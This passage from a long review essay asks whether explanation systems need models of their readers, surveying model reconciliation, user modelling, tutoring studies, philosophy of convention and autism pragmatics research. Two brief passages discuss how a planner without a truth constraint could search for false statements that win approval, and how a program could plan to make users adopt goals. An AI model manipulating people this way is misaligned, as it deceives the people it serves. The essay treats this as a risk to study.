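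The second row gives the smallest explanation, a single fact. But if she later learns that the torso must also be down, she is in the situation of the fourth row, and the plan stops making sense to her. The explanation in the last row takes two facts, but it remains valid whatever else she learns about Fetch.

Knowing Mᴴ can make explanations much shorter. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated people's models by deleting random parts of the planner's. In a block-stacking task, the two models differed in ten places, and the smallest explanation needed only two or three. In a delivery task, it needed at least four of the five differences. Finding the smallest explanation can be slow. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

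The smallest explanation is not always the best one, either. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, notes that there can be several minimal explanations, and users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. To choose among them, a program would need information about the user that Mᴴ does not contain.

The definition also has a more basic fault: it requires only that the person accept the plan, not that she understand it. Suppose she wrongly believes that Fetch has to tuck its arm to fit through doorways, and the route includes a doorway. The plan is already optimal in her model, so the smallest explanation is empty and she learns nothing. If she ever steers Fetch across an open hall herself, she may leave the arm out and tip the robot over.

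Only the requirement that every change agree with Mᴿ prevents this method from being deceptive. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without it, the planner could produce explanations that are false according to Mᴿ. The same search would then look for the smallest set of statements, true or false, that makes a person approve of the plan. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation.

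### Trials with a known reader

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, took three properties of explanations from Miller's review and meant model reconciliation to have all of them. Explanations are contrastive (they compare what happened with an alternative), selective (they pick a few causes out of many) and social (the explainer draws on a picture of what the other person thinks). Miller's review is good evidence that people use such a picture when they explain, but it doesn't show that an explanation fails without one.

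The 2018 paper reports two studies set in a mock search-and-rescue mission, in which fallen rubble has made the commander's map of a building out of date. In the first study, 22 people played the robot. They saw both the robot's map and the commander's, and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify a series of routes. With no limit on length, most people marked every difference, while most of those asked to be brief marked only the smallest set of corrections that justified the route. People arrived at minimal explanations without training, at least when they could see the other person's model.

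In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They earned points for judging correctly whether a route was the best available and lost a few for each explanation they requested. The great majority of those who asked for explanations judged correctly. None of the routes was impassable, so the study does not show whether explanations would help people catch a plan that could not work.

About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people being imperfect route-finders. A full record of what somebody believed about the building therefore did not predict when she would want help, which could be a reason to model people in more depth. However, the robot could have given the commander the same information without knowing her map,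 by sending its own and letting her spot the changes. Knowing her map made the message shorter, which matters to somebody running a rescue.

### Finding the reader's level from her question

Outside an experiment, a robot rarely knows exactly what a person believes. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) assume that the person's model is a simplified version of the robot's, with facts missing. The robot estimates which facts are missing from the person's model by using the alternative plan the person proposes.

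In their example, a rover returns to its base to recharge before it collects a rock sample, because sampling requires a battery above 75%. One observer asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. Her plan makes sense only to somebody who doesn't know about the battery requirement, so the rover tells her about it. An engineer asks why the rover doesn't charge from its solar cells on the way. She evidently knows about the battery, so she needs to hear that the solar panels are not active.

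The program considers every simplified model in which the proposed plan would work, selects those that lack the most facts, and looks for the minimum-cost set of facts that would make the plan fail in all of them. Adding facts to a model of this kind can only add obstacles to a plan, so a set that defeats the plan in those models also defeats it in the person's actual model, whichever candidate that is. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, when the models differ only in which facts they leave out, the robot loses nothing by not knowing which model the person has.

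They recommend the method partly because the robot doesn't have to know or learn the human model, even if some of the person's beliefs are wrong. The drawback is some repetition, since the robot describes every use of a fact and she may already know a few of them. So much of what the most developed version of the individual view achieves comes from a single question. The robot draws a conclusion about what she may not know, but it needs no account of how she came to her beliefs, what she is attending to or how she feels.

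The user study in the same paper supports the more modest claim that leaving things out makes explanations easier to use. Twenty-eight students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Whenever they tried an invalid move, half got an explanation based on the full model of the game and half got one based on a simplified model. Those with the simplified explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, against 200.9 for the others, and rated their workload at 8.4 on a 20-point scale, against 10.1. The groups were small. The program also chose what to include based on the move that had just failed, not on an estimate of what the player knew, so the study doesn't show that a model of the individual is the best way to decide what to leave out.

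### Assuming something about a reader and representing her

Kass and Finin write that any system that interacts with people can be said to have an implicit user model, if only because its designer made assumptions about them. In that sense, the beam sheet and a road sign have one too. But a builder who makes stairs with 18-centimetre steps also assumes something about the people who will climb them, and the stairs contain no representation of those people. The stairs simply work when the assumption holds. A representation is part of the program itself, so it can differ from one reader to the next and the program can use it for other purposes.

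The difference matters for safety because GUMAC, unlike the prover, records each user's misconceptions, and that record would be some help to a program built to exploit them.

Kass and Finin's argument has a gap. If users vary, somebody has to select what each of them reads, but it need not be the explainer. A report can open with a summary and put the derivations in an appendix. A writer can prepare one version for inspectors and another for homeowners, and let people pick. Variation among users therefore calls for individual models only if readers cannot make the selection well enough themselves.

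Some researchers have since moved towards weaker assumptions about the reader. Vasileiou and Yeoh argue that a program is usually unsure of most of what a person believes. If it guesses, its explanations may make no sense to her. If it relies only on what it is sure of, it has to treat her as knowing almost nothing, and its explanations will be too long. They propose giving the program a list of terms the person knows, along with any beliefs it is confident about. The list could come from the reader herself or, for second-year students, from a textbook.

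Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, assume that the reader starts with no knowledge of the system's model. Their program looks for the simplest version of the model that still answers the question, and estimates human effort by how long standard planning software takes to solve each version. In one test, people read why a traveller could not reach her destination within an hour and answered questions about it. Of the 30 people who got the simplified explanation, 22 passed an attention check, finished in time and gave a correct answer, compared with 18 of the 30 who got the full model. Those who succeeded took an average of 238 seconds with the simplified version and 394 with the full one. Everyone in a group read the same text, so this improvement did not require a model of the individual reader.

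Slightly more of the people who read the full model said they were satisfied with it, 90% against 85%. With about 50 people in the comparison, that gap could easily be chance. But the ratings did not reflect the large improvement in speed, which is a reason for caution about building models of readers from what they say they like.

Work on personalisation has continued with language models. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that predicts a user's expertise from the wording of each question and how the person types, then adjusts the answer. Beginners get more help with concepts, intermediate users get reusable rules, and experts get formal theory. The system uses fairly intrusive evidence about each individual, but it sorts people into broad classes.

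The individual view is strongest for readers who are mistaken without knowing it, like the user who answered a question about income with her property tax. She would not ask about her error or look it up in an appendix, and the writer of a standard investment report would have no reason to expect it. GUMAC could detect it only from what she said. A program that never hears from its readers has no such evidence, however well it can model minds.

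## The case for a rough picture of the reader, corrected by questions

An adviser who knew almost nothing about how investors think could have noticed the property-tax mistake once the user had spoken. People who hold the middle view think most explaining can work this way. The explainer pictures a general type of reader, such as a second-year student, writes for that type, and relies on the actual reader to ask about whatever she doesn't follow.

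### A teacher who guesses wrong

In *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, Moore and Paris (1992) reproduce part of a conversation about a student's assignment to write a calculator program for expressions such as 2 + 3 × 4. The program keeps two stacks, which are lists that grow and shrink at one end. One holds numbers and the other holds operators such as plus. It also needs each operator's precedence, the rank that puts multiplication before addition. The student doesn't know what kind of data belongs on the operator stack.

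The teacher suggests representing the operators as characters, then describes an alternative that gives each operator a code number, such as 1 for plus and 2 for minus. The student objects that plus and minus are both 1. He has confused the code with the precedence, which is the same for both. The teacher explains the difference, but the student says only "Oh... uh... uh...", and the teacher, who can tell little from this reply, tries another method. Later the student asks whether to store the operator or its precedence. The teacher says the operator, and the student asks, "Only?" The teacher then explains that anyone can work out the precedence from the operator, but not the operator from the precedence.

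The teacher gave that reason because the student kept asking. With a complete model of the student, he would have given it the first time. The transcript ends before showing whether the calculator worked, so the only sign of success is the student's right answer to a leading question. Still, the teacher dealt with two confusions he had not foreseen. Moore and Paris cite other studies in which expert advisers quickly assigned each client to a stereotype, a ready-made description of a type of person, and then refined or replaced it as the client reacted.

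### Common ground from a community and from a conversation

The psychologist Herbert Clark's account of common ground helps explain how the teacher managed. Common ground is what a speaker and hearer both know and know that they share. Clark separates communal common ground, which people share because they belong to the same community, from personal common ground, which two people build through what they have said, seen and done together.

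Notational conventions are communal, as are most genre norms. Once an engineer knows that her reader is also an engineer, she can write "E = 210 GPa" without asking whether he knows the symbol. In the calculator conversation, the speakers' communal knowledge meant that both knew what a stack was from the start. By the end, they also shared a distinction between codes and precedences that they had worked out together.

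Much of personal common ground consists of events that both parties could observe, so a program can keep a transcript of what it has told a reader without any theory of what she feels or wants. But the transcript has a serious weakness, because it doesn't show whether she understood.

Another psychologist, Raymond Nickerson, described in 1999 how people estimate what somebody else knows. They start from their own knowledge and discount whatever they realise is unusual about it, which gives them a picture of a typical other person. They then adjust that picture as they learn about the particular person, including through conversation. The usual error is to adjust too little and credit the other person with too much of one's own knowledge. Class-level reader models correspond to the picture of a typical person, and on the middle view, most of the remaining adjustment comes through questions.

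Susan Brennan and her colleagues suggested that the remaining adjustment may be small. They proposed that speakers often track just one or two simple facts about a partner, such as whether she has heard the story before or can see what the speaker sees. They called these "one-bit" models because each fact has only two possible values. For the beam calculation, a useful bit would be whether the reader has seen where the 48 comes from. The proposal is about people talking in real time, who have little attention to spare, so a writer with a week to prepare might do better. Still, it suggests that much ordinary adaptation needs very little information about the other person.

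### Doubts about learning more

The Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones doubted that programs could learn much more than this about their users. In *Realism about user modelling* (1989), she imagined programs with perfect command of language and asked what they could find out. In one invented example, a clerk uses a program to calculate an 89-year-old disabled widow's benefits. The widow says that her pension is 17 pounds and 3 pence and that a priest sometimes gives her 2 pounds. The program might conclude that she is honest, because she mentions pennies and gifts, but she may just like to be exact. It might infer from the priest that she is Catholic, but other churches have priests too. She hasn't mentioned her housing, either because she doesn't know it matters or because she is hiding it.

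Sparck Jones distinguished the facts about a person that the program needs for its main task from all the others. Age and disability determine the widow's benefit, and the benefit rules connect them, so the program can work out what to ask next and check one answer against another. Facts such as the widow's religion or her suspicion of officials might help the program word its replies, but they are endless and unconnected. Sparck Jones advised designers to pursue the facts needed for the task and mostly leave the rest alone.

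In another of her examples, a customer asks a travel program whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the program guesses his motive, it may recommend the Orient Express to someone short of money, but asking him may annoy him. The safest answer is a list of trains with times, types and prices, which lets the customer apply "his own model of himself".

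Sparck Jones (1991), in *Tailoring output to the user*, turned this into a general method for answering questions. A gardener in western Scotland asks whether some plants need a lot of watering. Perhaps he dislikes the work, can't afford the water or can't lift a heavy can. The program can cover all three possibilities by replying that the plants need water only in very dry weather, which is rare there, and then only a modest sprinkle each day. Sparck Jones admitted that this answer is slightly "plonking", and such answers get longer as the possible reasons multiply. The extra detail can even hinder people who know the subject well, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

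Kass disagreed. In *Implicit Acquisition of User Models in Cooperative Advisory Systems*, he held that rules for drawing conclusions from conversation could support most of the modelling that a human adviser did, though he had yet to test them in a working program. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the rules he and Finin later used dealt largely with what investors know about investments, which an adviser needs to know for the task anyway. Müller (2004) raised the doubt again after researchers turned to machine learning to build user models, warning in *Can user models be learned at all?* that they tended to run into similar problems each time they applied off-the-shelf methods.

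Sparck Jones assumed that programs would understand language fluently, and argued that a remark about three pence would still be weak evidence about the user. The fluency of today's language models therefore does not refute her. But she also assumed that programs would lack broad knowledge of the world and would have only a single session to learn about a user. A model trained on a wide range of text and given months of somebody's messages has more information to work with than the benefits program had. Her examples were also hypothetical, so they show how user modelling can go wrong but not how often it does.

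### How a program can answer "Huh?"

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, complained that expert systems could not clarify an explanation that a user had misunderstood. Moore and Paris described how to build a system that could. Their main example is an adviser that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. It recommends replacing the instruction (SETQ X 1) with (SETF X 1). Both put the value 1 into a storage location called X. SETQ works only for simple variables, which are locations named by a symbol. SETF also works for "generalized variables", which include locations inside a larger structure.

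The adviser starts from a "canonical user", a list of things every user should know, such as what a function is. It can add a stereotype, for example "system developer" or "novice". It then scans the user's program and assumes she understands the functions she has used. Finally, it asks what she wants to improve, and she chooses readability and maintainability. When she asks why she should make the replacement, the adviser goes through the following steps.

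1. **It sets a goal.** The goal describes the effect that the text should have on the user, in this case that she is persuaded to replace SETQ with SETF.
2. **It looks for a plan operator.** A plan operator is a rule for reaching one kind of goal. It specifies an effect, the conditions for using the rule, a main point to express and sometimes supporting points. The operator for persuasion requires the action to be a step towards something the user wants.
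3. **It checks the conditions.** Conditions about Lisp are strict, because the adviser trusts its knowledge of Lisp. Conditions about the user are not, because its model of her may be incomplete. The adviser can go ahead without meeting one, provided that it records an assumption. Here it finds six purposes that the replacement serves. It knows that the user shares two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain, and picks the more specific one.
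4. **It breaks the goal into smaller goals** until each is a single statement, and saves the whole plan. One statement mentions generalized variables, which the user's program gave no sign that she knew about. In its terse mode the adviser uses the term anyway and notes beside that statement, "assumes she knows what this is".

The user reads the explanation and replies, "Huh?" The adviser searches the saved plan for anything that might have gone wrong, finds the note, and sets a goal of explaining generalized variables. Three operators could do this, and it chooses the one that connects the new idea to the most things she already knows (four, compared with two for each of the others). It then builds up the explanation from simple variables.

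She says "Huh?" again. This time the plan contains no assumptions that could explain her confusion, so the adviser concludes that the explanation itself failed and tries another method. Its rule for such cases is to give examples. Her program used two functions that pick out the parts of a pair, so the adviser offers those parts as examples of generalized variables.

Two vague complaints have led to two relevant answers. To give the first, the adviser only had to remember which term it had used without explaining, and it needed no insight into the user's confusion. A writer could do the same for any document by listing the terms they left unexplained and the steps they skipped.

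The adviser recovers more easily from a gap in its model of the user than from an error. If the model wrongly lists generalized variables as something the user knows, the adviser records no assumption about them and so has none to find. It then tries to replan the whole explanation and, if it has no other strategy, shows her a menu of questions that includes "What is a generalized variable?" The adviser also treats the user's knowledge as a subset of its own, so it can represent what she doesn't know but not what she wrongly believes. It could record that an inspector had never heard of fixed supports, but not that she mistakenly thinks this beam has them.

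Questions were not essential in this example, either, because the adviser also has a verbose mode that defines unfamiliar terms straight away. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) show a four-sentence version of the same advice that defines a generalized variable in its last sentence. A user who read it might have had no reason to say "Huh?" The terse version saves reading for people who already know the term. Moore and Paris demonstrated the method with worked examples but did not measure how many real users it helped.

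The program also would not satisfy somebody who wanted a system without human models. It represents what a user believes and wants, and it plans each text by the effect it should have on her. That is mild in a program that recommends SETF, but a manipulative program would also plan to get the user to adopt a goal. A more cautious system could keep the record of unexplained terms and drop the goals about persuading people. It could still answer the first "Huh?", but it could not justify its advice by what the user wants.

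### How well tutors know their students

If people built accurate models of each other during conversation, a designer might reasonably want programs to do the same. These models should be most accurate in one-to-one tutoring, since the tutor has a single student and can ask anything. In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997) tested whether tutors form such models. They had 11 undergraduates in biology and nursing teach 13- and 14-year-olds about the circulation of the blood. Twice in each session, the student drew and described blood's path through the body while the tutor drew what he or she thought the student believed. Equipment failures left 15 usable pairs.

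The students lacked 46% of the 38 facts on the researchers' list, and the tutors were fairly good at recognising these gaps, identifying 63% of them. The tutors were very poor at recognising errors, noticing only 7% of the incorrect ideas students expressed. The researchers also sorted the drawings into seven overall models of the circulation. Tutors identified the student's model 82% of the time when it was correct and 15% of the time when it was incorrect.

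Overall, the tutors were right in 53% of cases. The percentages imply that about 57% of the students' drawings showed the correct model, so a tutor who always assumed that the student was right would have scored slightly higher. Jeong and colleagues concluded that novice tutors don't build detailed models of their students, and seem to assume that students know whatever they have been told. Under a similar rule, the Lisp adviser could mark an idea as known if it had explained the idea and the user asked nothing further.

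Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues report in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment* (2010) that a larger analysis by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) also found that tutors judged correct understanding fairly well but missed false beliefs. The 2010 study repeated the test in Germany with 22 university biology students, each teaching one child of about 12.

| What the tutors judged after the session | Children's actual results | What tutors believed |
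|---|---|---|
| Questions the child would get right | 49% | 58% |
| Questions the child would get wrong | 43% | 26% |
| Children with a correct model of the circulation | 36% | 82% |

On the remaining questions, the child could choose "don't know". Tutors predicted a child's exact answer 43% of the time. Tutors who knew more biology judged the children more accurately (correlations of 0.47 and 0.48 on the two kinds of test), which suggests that some apparent insight into people is knowledge of the subject.

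Herppich and colleagues also found that children learned more when their tutors judged them accurately, with a correlation of 0.59. This is the best evidence here for modelling individuals, but the children's learning may partly explain the tutors' accuracy. Tutors who tend to assume that a child is right will look more accurate with children who have learned the material. The study measured learning by how good the child's model was at the end, so an able child would score well and also make such a tutor look accurate.

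These results weaken the claim that people model individual readers when they explain things, because tutors teach without doing so. They also weaken the middle view, because the tutors had rough models and a live conversation, which should have been enough to correct those models, and still missed nearly all the mistakes.

### Readers who do not know what to ask

A reader can ask about an unfamiliar term, but not about a mistake she doesn't know she has made. Asking whether she understands is unlikely to reveal it either. Person, Graesser and colleagues analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods. They found that the undergraduates' answers to questions such as "Do you understand?" were a very misleading guide to what they understood, and that the quality of their own questions was only a marginal guide. The most reliable sign was the quality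 of their answers to other questions.

So an explainer that wants to catch hidden mistakes should ask a question whose answer depends on the point. An inspector who is asked how the ends of the beam are held will reveal her mistake in a few words, even if the explainer didn't suspect it. Jeong and colleagues found some evidence for this approach. Each tutor taught one student freely, then taught a second using only prompts that asked the student to explain more and gave no information about the subject. Tutors detected none of the incorrect ideas when they taught freely and 13% when they used prompts. Their recognition of gaps rose from 54% to 70%. But there were only 5 usable pairs in one condition and 10 in the other, and the prompted sessions always came second, so practice may account for part of the difference.

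An explainer can't test every point this way, and has to choose the ones where people tend to go wrong. This requires a class-level model in the form of a list of common errors. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing language models on teaching skills, is based on research into this knowledge. It reports that students learn more from teachers who can predict the most common wrong answer to a question, and that this skill is separate from knowing the right answer.

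Experts are not especially good at predicting students' mistakes. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) used a standard test of mechanics, in which at least a third of students chose the same wrong answer to 11 of the questions. Instructors predicted these popular errors better than chance on 8 of the 11, and graduate students on 5. In a later study of electricity and magnetism, *Teaching assistants' performance at identifying common introductory student difficulties* (2020), many teaching assistants said they found it hard to look at a question as a student would. The paper suggests that they might do better by asking what idea could lead a student to each wrong answer before choosing the most popular one.

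Teachers can count wrong answers on old tests and give a program the totals, so it doesn't have to imagine anything to get such a list. The list is still a human model in the broad sense that safety researchers use, but it is short and fixed, and a reviewer can read it. A system given only the fact that inspectors often mistake simple supports for fixed ones could put the supports at the top of the sheet for every inspector, but it could not identify which inspector was about to make the mistake.

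Language models make the conversational part of this view easy to try. A reader can ask for a shorter answer or one written for a building inspector, and the model can ask what she already knows. These exchanges help a reader who can describe what she needs, but they help less when she is wrong without knowing it, unless the model can recognise the error in what she writes. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reviews tests of that ability on mathematics students' work. In one, models became much less accurate at identifying a student's misconception as the list of possible misconceptions grew. In another, frontier models had trouble checking a student's steps, particularly when the final answer was correct.

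A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the method fails for almost any other fraction. An explainer that looks only at the answer will move on, much as the biology tutors did. Asking to see the student's working, or setting a second fraction such as 26/63, would expose the mistake.

Sparck Jones found a harder version of this difficulty in libraries. People searching for scientific literature can't properly specify the information they want because they don't have it yet. Librarians interview them at length, but the transcripts Sparck Jones discusses show that even librarians may not find it useful or possible to model these people in much detail. An explainer can make it easier for readers to ask questions by showing them what they can ask. Moore and Paris's adviser let a user highlight any part of an explanation and see a menu of the questions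 it could answer about that part. A menu can show a reader a question she would not have thought of, but she still has to suspect that she needs to ask about the passage.

### Documents that nobody can question

The middle view depends most on conversation, so it has least to offer a writer whose reader can't reply. An engineer who opens the beam calculation in forty years may have nobody to ask. Sparck Jones considered a small case, a one-way message from a program to a factory worker. The program could tell him to shut a valve if the flow is "abnormally lumpy". That works if he is experienced, and the program would have to know that he is. It could instead tell him to shut the valve if any lump is larger than his hand, or if the gaps between bursts last longer than three seconds. This version works for almost anyone because it replaces a judgement with a measurement.

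Writers of technical documents often do the same. "Simply supported at both ends, free to rotate" leaves less to the reader's judgement than "standard supports". This makes the text longer, and it works only where the writer notices that a phrase calls for judgement. Writers who share the reader's training may not notice, as Nickerson's account would predict.

A program could keep a record of assumptions like the one in the Lisp adviser, then print at the end every term and step it took for granted, with a definition or derivation for each. The engineer in forty years would then have answers to many of the questions she might have asked, though not to those that arise from a mistake the writer never imagined.

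The writer can also collect questions before the document is final. If three out of ten inspectors misread the supports in a draft, the writer can state them more prominently in the next version, which helps every later reader. Ganesalingam and Gowers used the blog comments on their program's proofs in much the same way.

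## Whether people can use conventions without modelling minds

All three views treat knowing a convention and knowing a reader as different kinds of knowledge. The most influential philosophical account of convention casts doubt on this, because it defines a convention partly by what people expect of one another. If an engineer needs beliefs about what other engineers believe to use millimetres properly, then nobody can know the conventions without knowing something about minds.

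### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis published that account in 1969. He started from coordination problems, in which people do well by making matching choices and can match in more than one way. For example, structural drawings often give lengths without units, and a builder who reads "4000" in millimetres takes it to mean four metres. Another unit would work just as well if the engineer and the builder both used it.

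The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's conditions for a regularity in a group's behaviour to count as a convention. For driving on the right, they are:

1. Everyone drives on the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to do so.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of left and right.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone drive on the right, as long as at least all but one do.
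5. Everyone would prefer that everyone drive on the left, as long as at least all but one did.

The fifth condition captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary. All five must also be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions. A revised version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, still requires common knowledge and adds that each person's belief that others conform must give that person a reason to conform.

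Read literally, this means that every driver has beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, but Lewis did not think people work through these layers. In *Convention*, Lewis (1976) replied to a critic by agreeing that people eat soup with a spoon out of habit. He argued that the habit lasts only because they expect others to use spoons and prefer to do the same. If they began to expect everyone else to pour soup through a funnel, they would think of the alternatives at once. People can act on such an expectation for years without thinking about it.

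A more relevant example in the same reply is a boss who wants the addresses on his envelopes spaced in the usual way but never addresses one himself. He has a machine programmed to do it, and it single-spaces every address. Lewis held that the boss belongs to the population in which the convention prevails and the machine does not. So even on the most demanding account, something with no expectations can produce perfectly conventional work if somebody who has them set it up. Ganesalingam and Gowers were in the boss's position when they built their theorem prover.

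### Following a convention without the beliefs

Other philosophers doubted that even the people involved need all these attitudes. In 1975 Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional. In his view it is arbitrary because the society arrived at it by historical accident and its members could have learned a different one with similar effort. Burge's example removes the need to know about alternatives, but the believers could still expect their neighbours to speak as they do.

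Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, removed more of the need to model other minds. Millikan defines a conventional act as one that people copy from earlier acts, directly or through training, and whose function does not fully determine its form. For example, people in each culture stand a certain distance apart when they talk. When a newcomer stands too close, the other person backs away, and the newcomer eventually learns the right distance without noticing that there is a rule. A whole population could learn to drive on one side in the same way, purely as a skill for avoiding oncoming cars. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, Millikan argues that such patterns spread partly through the weight of precedent and need no rational underpinning.

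Many of Lewis's critics still required members of a group to know that they and others conform. Stotts argues against this requirement in the more recent *Conventions without knowledge of conformity*. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that one person can have conventions that coordinate her past and future selves. For example, an engineer might always mark doubtful figures with a dot in her private notebook. To read the notebook ten years later, she has to remember what the dot means, but not how she felt when she wrote it.

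These philosophers disagree about what makes something a convention, but the answer need not settle what a person must know to use one. Governments negotiated the International System of Units, and an intergovernmental conference maintains it. The delegates had to find out what other countries would accept, but a student who writes 0.0087 m as 8.7 mm needs to know only that "milli" means a thousandth. Likewise, Lewis may be correct that the convention of driving on the right would collapse if drivers stopped expecting it of one another, but a learner can pass her test by keeping right.

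A user needs to know which convention applies, and can be mistaken about it. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after one team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another team's software read the figures as newton-seconds, which made them too small by a factor of about 4.4. The navigators expected everyone to be using the agreed units, which is the kind of expectation Lewis describes, but they were wrong. Checking the units in the file would have helped them more than any insight into their colleagues' minds.

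So the conceptual argument allows that someone could use conventions without modelling anyone's mind. It takes experiments to find out whether real people ever use language this way.

### Two kinds of pragmatics

Most of the evidence comes from research on autism, a developmental condition whose diagnosis includes lasting difficulties with social communication. Psychologists once attributed nearly all of these difficulties to a problem with theory of mind. Pragmatics is the skill of using and understanding language in ways that fit the context. If those psychologists were right, and if pragmatics always required modelling the speaker, autistic people should find every part of it hard.

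Clara Andrés-Roqueta and Napoleon Katsos proposed in *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind* (2017) that researchers had been treating two skills as one. One of them, linguistic pragmatics, requires only grammar, vocabulary and the norms of conversation. Someone who says "some of the apples are in the boxes" when all of them are has said something true but less informative than it should be. A child can object if she knows what "some" and "all" mean, knows that speakers should be informative, and can see the boxes.

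Social pragmatics also requires an idea of what the speaker thinks. In one story that researchers use, David puts eggs into a cake mixture without removing the shells, and his father says, "What a clever boy you are, David!" The words and the norm of truthfulness suggest that the father admires David. To understand the remark, a child has to recognise that the father believes the opposite.

Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos, in *A distinction between linguistic- and social-pragmatics* (2020), tested the proposal with 80 Spanish-speaking children. Twenty were autistic and aged 4 to 10. Twenty had developmental language disorder, a marked delay in grammar or vocabulary without the social features of autism, and matched the autistic children in understanding of grammar. The other 40 had neither condition: 20 matched the autistic children in age, and 20 were younger and matched them in understanding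 of grammar.

In the test of linguistic pragmatics, the children corrected a cartoon cavegirl who was learning Spanish as she described which of five boxes contained toys. In the 24 trials that counted, her statement was true but not informative enough. In the test of social pragmatics, the children heard six short stories involving jokes, lies, irony and the like, and explained why a character had said what they did. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos also gave two standard tests of false belief. In one, the child finds a pencil in a sweet tube and predicts what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. In the other, a girl leaves the room, someone moves her ball, and the child says where she will look for it. The autistic group scored lower on these false-belief tests than each of the other three groups.

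| | Cavegirl's descriptions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children compared with those with language disorder | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Compared with younger children matched in grammar | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Compared with children of the same age | Lower | Lower |
| Variation explained by language skills | 17% | 16% |
| Further variation explained by false-belief scores | No reliable contribution | 20% |

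The last two rows combine the two clinical groups. These results fit the proposal well, since children's grasp of false belief helped to predict how they did with the stories but not with the boxes.

Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos acknowledge two weaknesses in the study that bear on this pattern. The children had to explain the stories aloud, but with the cavegirl they only had to say "right" or "wrong", so part of the contrast could come from the effort of putting an explanation into words. The statistical analysis also pooled the autistic children with those who had language disorder, so a general difference between the groups could have produced the link between false belief and the stories.

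### Kissine's argument

In *Autism, constructionism, and nativism* (2021), the linguist Mikhail Kissine argued more broadly from studies of this kind that much language use is "egocentric", meaning that people interpret words in context only from their own point of view. Autistic people's understanding of metaphor depends more on their vocabulary than on their theory of mind, and they can recognise that "Can you move the circle?" may be a request. Irony remains hard even for autistic adults with typical verbal ability. In one study, autistic adults who struggled with irony had no trouble with indirect requests.

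Kissine and his colleagues described five autistic boys in Tunisia who had become fluent in Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people around them did not use at home, by watching television and videos. If someone can learn a language from a screen that never responds to him, he might learn a notation from documents in the same way. Critics replied that the boys had probably learned some everyday Arabic from their parents first, and so already knew what a language was. Kissine answered that the data did not establish that the everyday Arabic came first.

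His review also reports that verbal autistic children and adults often have trouble making clear who or what they are referring to, telling a story coherently and leaving out what the listener already knows. An explainer uses all of these skills. Nearly all of these difficulties arise when someone has to produce words for others, while nearly all the successes are in understanding other people's words. The evidence is therefore much stronger that a reader can interpret conventional language without modelling the writer than that a writer can do without a model of the reader. A beam calculation avoids some of the difficulty because its format already sets what to mention and in what order.

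### When speaker and listener know different things

Mazzarella and Noveck (2021), in *Pragmatics and mind reading*, thought Kissine had drawn his conclusion too quickly. They pointed to an experiment in which a puppet and the participant could both see into only two of three boxes. The puppet said, "Some of the boxes have strawberries", and the experimenter asked whether there were any in the third box. The sensible answer is "I don't know", because the puppet hadn't seen inside it either. Autistic participants gave this answer much less often than others did, and mostly said no. They had applied the usual rule, that "some" implies "not all", even though the puppet didn't know enough for it to apply.

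They also argued that understanding speech is always a form of mind-reading, carried out by a specialised mechanism that differs from the one people use to predict behaviour. This mechanism could work normally in an autistic person and still fail at irony, because other parts of the mind would not supply it with information about the speaker's beliefs. But when the mechanism works in its simplest mode, the listener accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough and need not represent the speaker's mental states. An explainer who could work in that mode would satisfy most people who want a system without a model of its readers. Kissine objected in *Facing the complexity of language in autism (Response to commentators)* (2021) that if all communication counts as mind-reading by definition, no experiment could show otherwise.

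Katsos and Andrés-Roqueta (2021), in *Where next for pragmatics and mind reading*, agreed with Kissine that people often don't need to read minds, and tried to specify when they do. They argued that the need to do so depends on the situation, not on whether the words are ironic or literal. If speaker and listener can both assume that they know the same things, the listener can interpret the words as if she had spoken them herself. If their knowledge differs, she has to work out what the speaker knows.

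They and their colleagues tested this on 33 non-autistic six-year-olds who had all passed false-belief tests. Each child saw four cards, and in some trials one of them was hidden from the speaker, who said, "Pick the card with pears."

- When the speaker could see both a card with only pears and a card with pears and bananas, all 33 children reliably chose the one with only pears. A speaker who wanted the other card would have mentioned the bananas.
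- When two cards fitted the request equally well but one was hidden from the speaker, 14 of the 33 reliably chose the card that the speaker could see.
- When the card with only pears was the hidden one, the speaker must have meant the card with pears and bananas. Only 4 children reliably worked this out, along with 27 of 36 adults.

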